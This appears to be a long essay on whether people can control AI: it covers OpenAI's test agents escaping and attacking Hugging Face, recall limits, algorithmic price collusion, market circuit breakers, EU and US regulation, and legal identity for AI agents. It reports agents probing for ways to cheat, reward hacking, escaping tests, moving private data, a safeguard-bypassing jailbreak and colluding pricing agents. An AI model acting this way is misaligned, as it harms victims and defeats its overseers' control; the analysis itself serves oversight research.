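The pessimists' best evidence concerns the control loop. In July OpenAI had the relevant observations for weeks, but neither the people who had made them nor the people who could act on them put them together. The September escape went better. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected it within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. By then OpenAI had a rule that staff should pause suspicious activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to Help Net Security's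 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If the allegation is true and the rule applied, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin, though two hours is still a great improvement on the earlier seven weeks.

Agents can take many actions in two hours, which is a problem of requisite variety. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 150 an hour. At that rate, they would take 75 actions within OpenAI's 30-minute limit and 300 in two hours. OpenAI has many possible responses, such as ending a run, cutting off the internet or locking away a model, but most require a person to act. OpenAI says it wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically, which would be faster but would also stop some harmless and expensive runs.

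Goal alignment failed in July, and OpenAI had contributed to the failure. When it examined a training run behind the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data, but OpenAI cannot yet rely on such refusals. To address a cause it found, it is now training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible.

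The claim that the failures were "mostly confined to tests" needs qualifying, because the agents started in tests but ended up on other people's servers, and because it covers only the failures that somebody noticed. Still, there is no good evidence of a large escape from a product in ordinary use. Some people suspected AI when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, but the reported causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

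On this evidence, developers can stop a system they run themselves once they know there is a reason to. They have much less control over what it does before then. The July attack was also small on the scale used by Stix and colleagues, which depends partly on how hard the harm is to interrupt, and stopping a test is among the easiest interruptions.

### Recalling a model

OpenAI paused only its own systems, and no customer's business depended on the research model. A released model is different because customers' businesses may depend on it, even if it still runs on the developer's servers and customers only reach it over the internet.

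Technically, the developer can withdraw such a model from all users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model at the time, within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively. Users lost very little because the previous version was still available. That August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but so many people protested that it soon restored the old model for paying users. These people had grown attached to the model, and businesses that have built their customer service on a model have stronger reasons to object to losing it.

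If 50,000 businesses would each lose £2,000 a day without a model, switching it off would cost them £100 million a day in total. A developer that suspects a dangerous fault but can't yet prove it would hesitate, and would probably look for a filter or a partial restriction first. It therefore matters that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 before release, when hardly anyone had anything to lose. A recall also leaves the model's past work in place. Withdrawing Mythos 5 would not have removed its software package from the 15 systems that had run it.

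Developers can't really recall models with open weights, because anyone can download the weights and run the model themselves. A developer can take down its own copy and ask sites such as Hugging Face to do the same, which makes new downloads harder. But it can't delete the copies people already have, see how those copies are used or make anyone install a correction. If 10,000 organisations had downloaded a faulty model and 99 per cent of them deleted it on request, 100 would still have it. Those 100 might include the users the developer was most worried about, who could remove the model's safeguards with further training.

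OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon be about as capable as those behind the July attack. If so, the next such attack may come from a model that its developer cannot stop. Whoever runs that copy of the model or, as in July, the victim would then have to stop it.

Open models also protect the businesses that use them. A firm with its own copy can test one version and keep it for years, and no supplier can give it eleven weeks' notice, as OpenAI gave Cursor. Publishing the weights transfers control from the developer to everyone who has a copy, including careful firms that may use that control better than the developer would.

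## Who controls a market in which automated systems deal with each other?

A market can produce a result that nobody chose even if every company in it fully controls its own software. The result depends on how the companies' systems respond to each other, and often nobody monitors those interactions or has the power to change them. In stock markets, exchanges and regulators have regained some control with automatic trading pauses. Most other markets have nothing similar.

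### A $23 million textbook

In spring 2011, someone in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies on sale, the cheaper at $1.7 million. Eisen followed the prices and found a pattern, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, software used by one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's software set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

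If bordeebook charges $100, profnath drops its price to $99.83 and bordeebook then raises its own to $126.84. Each daily round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price rises nearly 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a $100 book passes $1 million after 39 days. On 18 April the price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping.

Both rules were reasonable on their own. Profnath presumably wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't have the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it had to charge enough to cover that purchase. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller had set a price by hand and left it alone. The price rose because the two ratios multiplied to more than 1, which neither seller had chosen.

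Still, either seller could have stopped the spiral alone by setting a maximum price or checking the listing. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. UPI (2011) reports that Eisen thought an Amazon employee had probably intervened, while Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, attributes the intervention to profnath. Whoever intervened seems to have left the pricing rules in place, because the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April.

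Hardly anyone suffered, because used copies were available from $35.54 and no human buyer would pay millions for a textbook. In the stock market, software also does much of the buying, so trades may go through before a person notices that the price is absurd.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about 36 minutes. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trading records of the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

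Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) names as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. In an earlier sale on this scale, the company used human traders and programs that considered the price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program was to finish within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

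The program relied on trading volume as a sign that there were enough buyers. High-frequency firms were among the first buyers, but they don't like to hold contracts for long and soon began selling too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The firms were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. If such trading raises the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program sells 9,000 in the next minute instead of 1,800, even though there are no new buyers.

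By 2.45 pm the E-mini had lost 5.1 per cent, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Its price steadied when trading resumed, and it gained 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. The fall had spread to shares, because arbitrage firms had been buying cheap E-minis and selling shares to offset them. Some shares kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Between 2.40 and 3 pm, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2.40 levels.

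Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency firms made the crash worse but didn't cause it. The regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), drew on an early version of the same analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

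Waddell & Reed's program followed the company's instructions, and the high-frequency firms' software kept their holdings small, as intended. Each firm still controlled its own system, but a firm could not have stopped the fall in prices by switching its software off, because that would have removed another possible buyer. Many firms did pause their systems that afternoon, and prices fell further.

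### Circuit breakers

A pause for the whole market works only if everyone observes it, so exchanges and regulators have to impose it. American exchanges introduced such "circuit breakers" in 1988, but the fall in May 2010 was too small to trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC, which regulates American stock markets, approved five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved sharply. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that these pauses began only after a trade at an extreme price, so mistaken trades sometimes triggered them.

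A mechanism called "limit up-limit down" replaced them from 2013. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $50 and its band is 5 per cent, nobody can trade it below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The SEC also tightened the market-wide rules. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 now halts trading for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes late in the day, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

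In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, falling share prices triggered the market-wide halt four times, once just one second after trading opened. The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were assessing their own rules, with advice from trading firms, but academic research also suggests that the halts helped. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after reopening, but that the halts increased purchases of the worst-hit shares. Both studies concern a market reacting to bad news, so they are weaker evidence about a crash that begins with software.

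The safeguards for individual shares have a worse record. On 24 August 2015 another flash crash disrupted trading in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Markets Media attributes the disruption partly to a breakdown of the mechanisms meant to prevent such volatility.

Circuit breakers restore requisite variety by giving people time to respond. They give regulators some control over whether trading stays orderly, though they don't let anyone decide what a share is worth. Such controls are easier to impose in a stock market because most orders go through a limited number of exchanges that all follow the SEC's rules. Amazon could similarly have capped the price of *The Making of a Fly* on its own site, but nobody could pause all the separate websites that sell coffee machines.

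### Pricing software that learns to charge more

A price that is somewhat too high is harder to notice than a market crash. Suppose two shops each pay £100 for a coffee machine and would charge £147 if they competed. If their pricing agents settle at £177, the price looks ordinary, neither owner asked for it, and both are pleased with their profits.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could learn this by itself. They used *Q-learning*, a simple form of machine learning in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. A situation here is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

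new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate *α* sets the weight given to one round, and *δ* sets the weight given to later profits. If *α* is 0.15 and *δ* is 0.95, a price's score rises from 100 to 100.45 when it earns a profit of 8 and leads to a situation whose best score is also 100. The programs try many prices at random early on, but later nearly always choose the one with the highest score.

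Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. The programs were given no information about demand, couldn't communicate except through prices, and weren't instructed to collude. On average they gained 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. At that rate, a shop that would earn £100 a week under competition and £150 in a cartel would earn £142.50. The extra profit was smaller with three or four sellers, but it didn't disappear.

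When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a round, the rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back. They interpreted this as a learned punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices and reaction to undercutting. But when they forced a program to raise its price, the rival usually cut its own, which is hard to explain as punishment for undercutting. They also found that undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but that the best possible departure from the shared price, which the programs had never tried, would have raised a program's profits by 17.5 per cent on average. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) similarly finds that prices become fixed once the programs stop experimenting.

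Customers pay the same whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects the remedy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different runs and switched off learning, 80 per cent of the increase over the competitive price disappeared. A shop that replaced its software might therefore lower prices by accident. The drop might not last, because Calvano and colleagues found that rematched programs partly relearned to charge high prices when learning stayed on.

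These simulations may not describe real shops well. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At 144 price changes a day, the coffee-machine shop's agent would need almost six years to complete 300,000 rounds, unless someone trained it in a simulation first. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) lists conditions under which collusion fails. For example, programs that couldn't see each other's prices learned to compete, and a more advanced program exploited a Q-learning one instead of colluding with it.

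### Petrol stations, traders and language models

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. In the 2020 version of their study, adopting the software raised margins by about 9 per cent at stations with local competitors, but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 per cent if both had apparently adopted the software, and didn't change if only one had.

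If the software had just been better at estimating what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The rise took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the software had to learn. But the researchers may have misidentified some of the stations that used the software, and they couldn't see how it worked. Their evidence that it weakened competition is therefore stronger than their evidence that it learned to collude.

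Trading software may have a similar effect. Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated speculators who used Q-learning to trade on private information, and found that they made more profit than they would have under competition. In markets with little random trading, the programs learned to trade cautiously, and to trade aggressively if the price suggested that another program had stopped being cautious. In markets with a lot of random trading, a program that lost money on an aggressive trade by chance gave that strategy a bad score and stopped trying it. Because all the programs made this mistake, they all traded cautiously and earned more. The economists call this second mechanism "artificial stupidity", and it doesn't require any program to anticipate its rivals.

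Language models can reach high prices without years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in each of 42 runs. At one price change every ten minutes, a run would take just over two days. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or price wars. Prices still rose above the competitive level.

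Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. In half the runs, the instructions repeated the importance of profit, and total profits came close to monopoly levels. In the other half, they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. They got similar results with the newer GPT-5.2. In a different simulated market, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model agents divided up the products between them.

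Fish and colleagues mention that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have begun to use generative AI for pricing. That doesn't show that any of them charges collusive prices, and a real airline faces more rivals and more varied customers than the simulated sellers did. But the experiment does make it look less useful for a competition authority to inspect a shop's instructions to its agent, because the authority might read "maximise long-run profit" and find nothing wrong.

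### RealPage and the limits of competition law

American competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices, but generally allows them to arrive at the same high price independently. This distinction works well enough when people use software to carry out an agreement. In 2015 a man who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers, who had all set their pricing software to match.

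The case of RealPage, a Texas company that sells software recommending rents to landlords, was less clear. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data about their leases, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. That December the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

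In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competitors' private data when recommending rents, and to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. It paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. By then, landlords and other defendants had agreed to pay more than $140 million to settle tenants' lawsuits.

Unlike the sellers of *The Making of a Fly*, RealPage could see data from many competitors and had designed the software that connected them. If the allegations were true, one supplier had a great deal of control over this market and tenants had very little. That made the market easier to correct than one that nobody directed, because the government had a single company to sue.

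Other courts have been reluctant to go further. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, which did not pool the hotels' confidential information. Legislators have concentrated on shared software too. New York has banned landlords from using programs that coordinate rents. Since January 2026, California has prohibited the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anti-competitive agreement in any industry.

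None of this clearly covers two shops whose separate agents learn to charge £177. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But it is hard to say what compliance would require. Although a court can order two shop owners to stop discussing prices, it can't sensibly forbid an agent to consider whether a rival will match a price cut, because any competent shopkeeper does that.

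### When many companies share a supplier

AI systems can also fail together when they depend on the same supplier, even if they don't respond to each other. Employers that share hiring software tend to reject the same applicants, and payment companies that rent the same fraud model all lose it when it fails. Each company's own records look no worse than if the failures were independent, so no company has much reason to change.

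In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting banks and hospitals. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows computers were affected, but many of them belonged to organisations that millions of people relied on. No AI agent was involved, but a similar fault in a widely used model could be just as disruptive if companies had no other way to do the work the model did.

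Nobody seems to have a good independent figure for how concentrated the supply of models is. Menlo Ventures estimated from a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88 per cent of the 2025 market for models that businesses use through a programming interface (40, 27 and 21 per cent respectively). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and shares of business use don't show which tasks depend on the models. If each company used one supplier and chose it in these proportions, two companies picked at random would have the same supplier about 28 per cent of the time.

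A shared supplier can also lead companies to make the same decisions while everything appears to be working. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) notes that firms with similar models or data may act more alike than their formal independence suggests. Choosing different suppliers may not fully prevent this. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

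A second supplier still helps in an outage, but the company that maintains the second system pays the whole cost, while some of the benefit goes to everyone else in the market. A company in full control of its own AI may reasonably decide that a second system isn't worth the money.

### Did anyone ever control the economy?

Markets have always produced results that nobody chose. Share prices crashed in 1929 without any computers, and petrol retailers in Perth, Australia, learned to raise their margins by following BP's price changes, apparently without an agreement. One could conclude that automation has not reduced human control of markets, because nobody was in control before.

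The economist Friedrich Hayek described the market as a "spontaneous order", which arises from people's actions without anyone designing it. In a 1945 essay he gave the example of a shortage of tin. The price rises, and people worldwide use less tin without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. No planner could collect all the knowledge that such prices bring together. Hayek saw the lack of a controller as an advantage and thought that someone who tried to take charge would probably make things worse.

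Chin and colleagues cite the computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee for the view that people can't lose control they never had. Lee thinks that humans and technology evolve together, and that engineers are more like a source of mutations than like designers. On his account, the two booksellers were mistaken if they thought they had ever controlled more than a small part of what their software would do.

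Hayek and Lee are right that nobody has lost control of the economy as a whole. But people can have some control over a market without choosing its results, much as Chin and colleagues' shepherd controls a flock without directing each sheep. People have influenced markets through prices, law, and companies' need for human buyers and workers. Automation affects each of these differently.

Prices guide people well only if they reflect what is scarce and what people want, and the price of *The Making of a Fly* reflected neither. Most pricing software still responds to stock and sales, often faster than a person could, and Hayek might well have approved of it. Prices become less useful mainly when software responds to other software, as it did in the Flash Crash, or learns to keep prices high.

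Laws that depend on finding an agreement between people have become somewhat less effective, while rules that limit what may happen in a market regardless of anyone's intentions, such as circuit breakers, have held up better.

People also have influence because companies need human workers, but that influence will shrink if AI can do the same work. Companies' need for human buyers seems more secure, at least while people decide what they are willing to pay. Someone who tells a shopping agent to buy *The Making of a Fly* for no more than $50 has the same protection as a buyer who looks at the page herself. An agent told only to buy the cheapest new copy could have spent over $18 million when the price peaked.

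## Can governments direct or stop commercial AI?

A government can take a commercial AI model off the market within hours if it has power over the company that runs it, as the US government showed in June 2026. Directing what AI companies do from day to day is much harder, because a government needs legal authority, enough information to know when to use it, and the willingness to accept some loss of growth or security. The European Union has wide authority over AI models but poor information about what those models do. The United States has few federal laws on AI, but its government acted quickly when it saw a security threat.

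### What Brussels can do to a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

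Even a fine of that size may not deter a developer that doubts it will have to pay. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion puts the chance of the maximum fine, €1.2 billion, at 5 per cent. The expected cost is €60 million, or about 13 hours of sales, and the company might accept that to release a model before its rivals.

Losing the European market would cost much more. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on sale, so the Commission would have had nothing to recall. And if it recalled a popular model, European businesses would bear much of the cost.

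The Commission also knows less about AI developers than its powers suggest. In late August its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one covering security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release, and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

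On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A stricter reporting duty would not solve that problem, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

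There is no public sign that the Commission had fined any developer under these powers by early December 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December, still describes the requests as a signal that enforcement has begun. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission won't use its powers. France's data protection authority took eight months to impose the first large fine under the EU's data protection law, €50 million on Google.

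A delay to another part of the Act matters more to many individuals. The Act classes software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers as high-risk, and requires human oversight and risk management for it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a job applicant whom an employer's software ranks low has to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

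The same amendment banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. A regulator can enforce this ban more easily than a duty to manage risk, because it can check what an app does by downloading it.

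### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of the same model with extra safeguards for public use. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the order came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

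The US government banned only foreigners from using Fable 5 and a second Anthropic model, but Americans lost access as well. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5.21 pm and that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Kahn (2026) reported that it did so that evening.

The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found one that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed how serious it was, saying that the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them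 without a jailbreak. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. Both accounts could be accurate if the jailbreak could do much more than the demonstration showed.

The department let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. But according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), neither side explained what had changed in Fable 5. The public therefore doesn't know whether the model became safer or the government became less worried.

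The suspension is the best evidence that a state can stop an advanced commercial model, but it also shows how uneven that ability can be. The government was willing to act against a company that investors valued at $965 billion, but lawyers questioned whether export controls can regulate access to a model. The government's information seems to have come largely from other companies, including Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models.

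The government also restricted a release without issuing an order. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the administration had approved, at the White House's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Such informal pressure is quick, but a customer left off the list has no formal decision to challenge.

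### American promises, inquiries and state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it directly.

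An AI company's public promise may have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has long treated broken public promises as deception. If a company advertised that an outside auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could probably sue. It would have a much weaker case if the company had hired an undemanding auditor.

The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so the inquiry may reveal a good deal even if it never leads to a penalty.

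Some states have passed their own laws. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and to report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies of this size. Illinois and California also have audit laws. An auditor with access to a company's records and the skill to interpret them could find incidents that the company has missed and so can't report.

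A state can also slow AI down without inspecting any model. Texas, for example, has paused the connection of data centres to its electricity grid. Such a pause is easy to enforce because nobody can hide a large data centre that needs power. But it delays careful and careless developers alike, leaves existing systems running, and may send the next data centre to another state.

### Products that states have blocked

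Several governments have won changes to AI products by blocking them. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after receiving promises of new safeguards.

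These blocks affected companies more than determined users. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing such blocks rose at the same time. When Italy acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the model's open weights remained available.

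China has more control over what its companies offer. Its rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to AI and to step in when someone appeared addicted or suicidal. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) describes two of the largest companies preparing to withdraw products before the deadline. China seems able to direct its domestic companies, at least where a rule concerns a visible feature. The withdrawals are much weaker evidence that China could detect an agent misbehaving inside a company's test environment.

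### Finding the owner of an AI agent

Penalties and lawsuits work only if someone can establish whose AI caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends out small open-source agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI visits, because one of the agents has used a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

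Hugging Face had the same difficulty in July, until OpenAI came forward. A criminal who had rented computers under a false name would not have come forward.

Arbel and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the AI itself. They think the law needs both, because an owner may be bankrupt or abroad, or may be careful and still unable to foresee what an agent will do. They argue by analogy that if a supermarket employee committed murder, it would be odd if the law could punish only the supermarket.

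To penalise an AI, the law has to target the right unit, which could be one copy of a model or several. If a court punished Anna whenever she or her identical twin, Betty, committed a crime, Betty would have no reason to behave unless she cared about Anna. If the twins cared only that one of them succeeded, the court would have to punish both. Copies of an AI model could be indifferent to each other or care only that one of them succeeds, and nobody can tell which by looking at them.

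Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and a public registry records its owners. It acts through a secret digital key, and whichever AI holds the key can give other agents limited permissions. In the internet example, one copy of the assistant might be allowed to inspect the network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check an agent's permission against the registry before dealing with it.

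Anything an agent does with a valid permission legally counts as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp can't blame a rogue assistant. This provides thin identity, because the registry links the A-corp to a human owner. Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and an A-corp that has to pay damages has less of both. The AI in charge should therefore have reason to share its key only with agents that have similar goals. A-corps that choose badly should run out of money and disappear.

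They argue that voluntary registration would not be enough, because a pedestrian doesn't choose which company's vehicle hits her, an agent may lie about who it works for, and some customers prefer not to know. They want the law eventually to require agents to show credentials in significant transactions and businesses to check those credentials, much as banks have to check who their customers are.

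The thin part of the proposal is quite practical, since websites already prove their identity with digital certificates billions of times a day. But it would have done little to prevent the July attack, because the agents broke in instead of requesting access. An agent that stole an A-corp's key could also act in the A-corp's name, and the proposed rule seems to leave the A-corp liable for what that agent does.

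Limited liability could also leave victims without full compensation. If an owner puts £5,000 into an A-corp and its agents cause £200,000 of damage, the victims may recover only £5,000. A court could make the owner pay more if the owner had underfunded the company, committed fraud or been negligent. Arbel and colleagues accept that the law may need to go further, perhaps as far as unlimited liability. Compulsory insurance could also cover the shortfall, if insurers were willing to provide it.

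The thick part is more speculative because it depends on AI systems responding sensibly to the threat of losing assets. The agents in the July attack responded to an incentive they had imagined, and an agent that misjudges a test in this way may also misjudge a lawsuit.

Arbel and colleagues consider three objections, including that they treat software as if it had human desires. They answer that an AI only has to behave as if it were pursuing goals, whether or not it feels anything. Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough wealth to turn on people. They reply that registered assets are visible and the state can confiscate them, and that other A-corps would have reason to resist because they profit from an orderly economy.

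The remaining objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by putting more of the economy under AI management. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that voters could ban A-corps from critical industries. This would require governments to tax and restrict very profitable businesses whose owners would presumably lobby against it.

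### Do the owners have control?

Alberto Garzón, an economist and former Spanish minister, thinks talk of runaway machines distracts from the people who own them. In *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026), he argues that AI can act only through infrastructure, permissions and objectives that people have provided. In his view, humanity isn't about to lose control of AI, because most people never had it: "a minority has always held that control." He concludes that the solution is to limit that minority's power.

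If Garzón is right, the remedy would be different. Suppose an employer's software records how long each worker spends away from her desk, exactly as the employer wants. The workers would need protections such as a law against the practice, a union strong enough to refuse it or a say in which software the company buys, rather than a better off switch. For society as a whole, the equivalents include competition law, taxes and public ownership. Garzón doesn't say which he favours.

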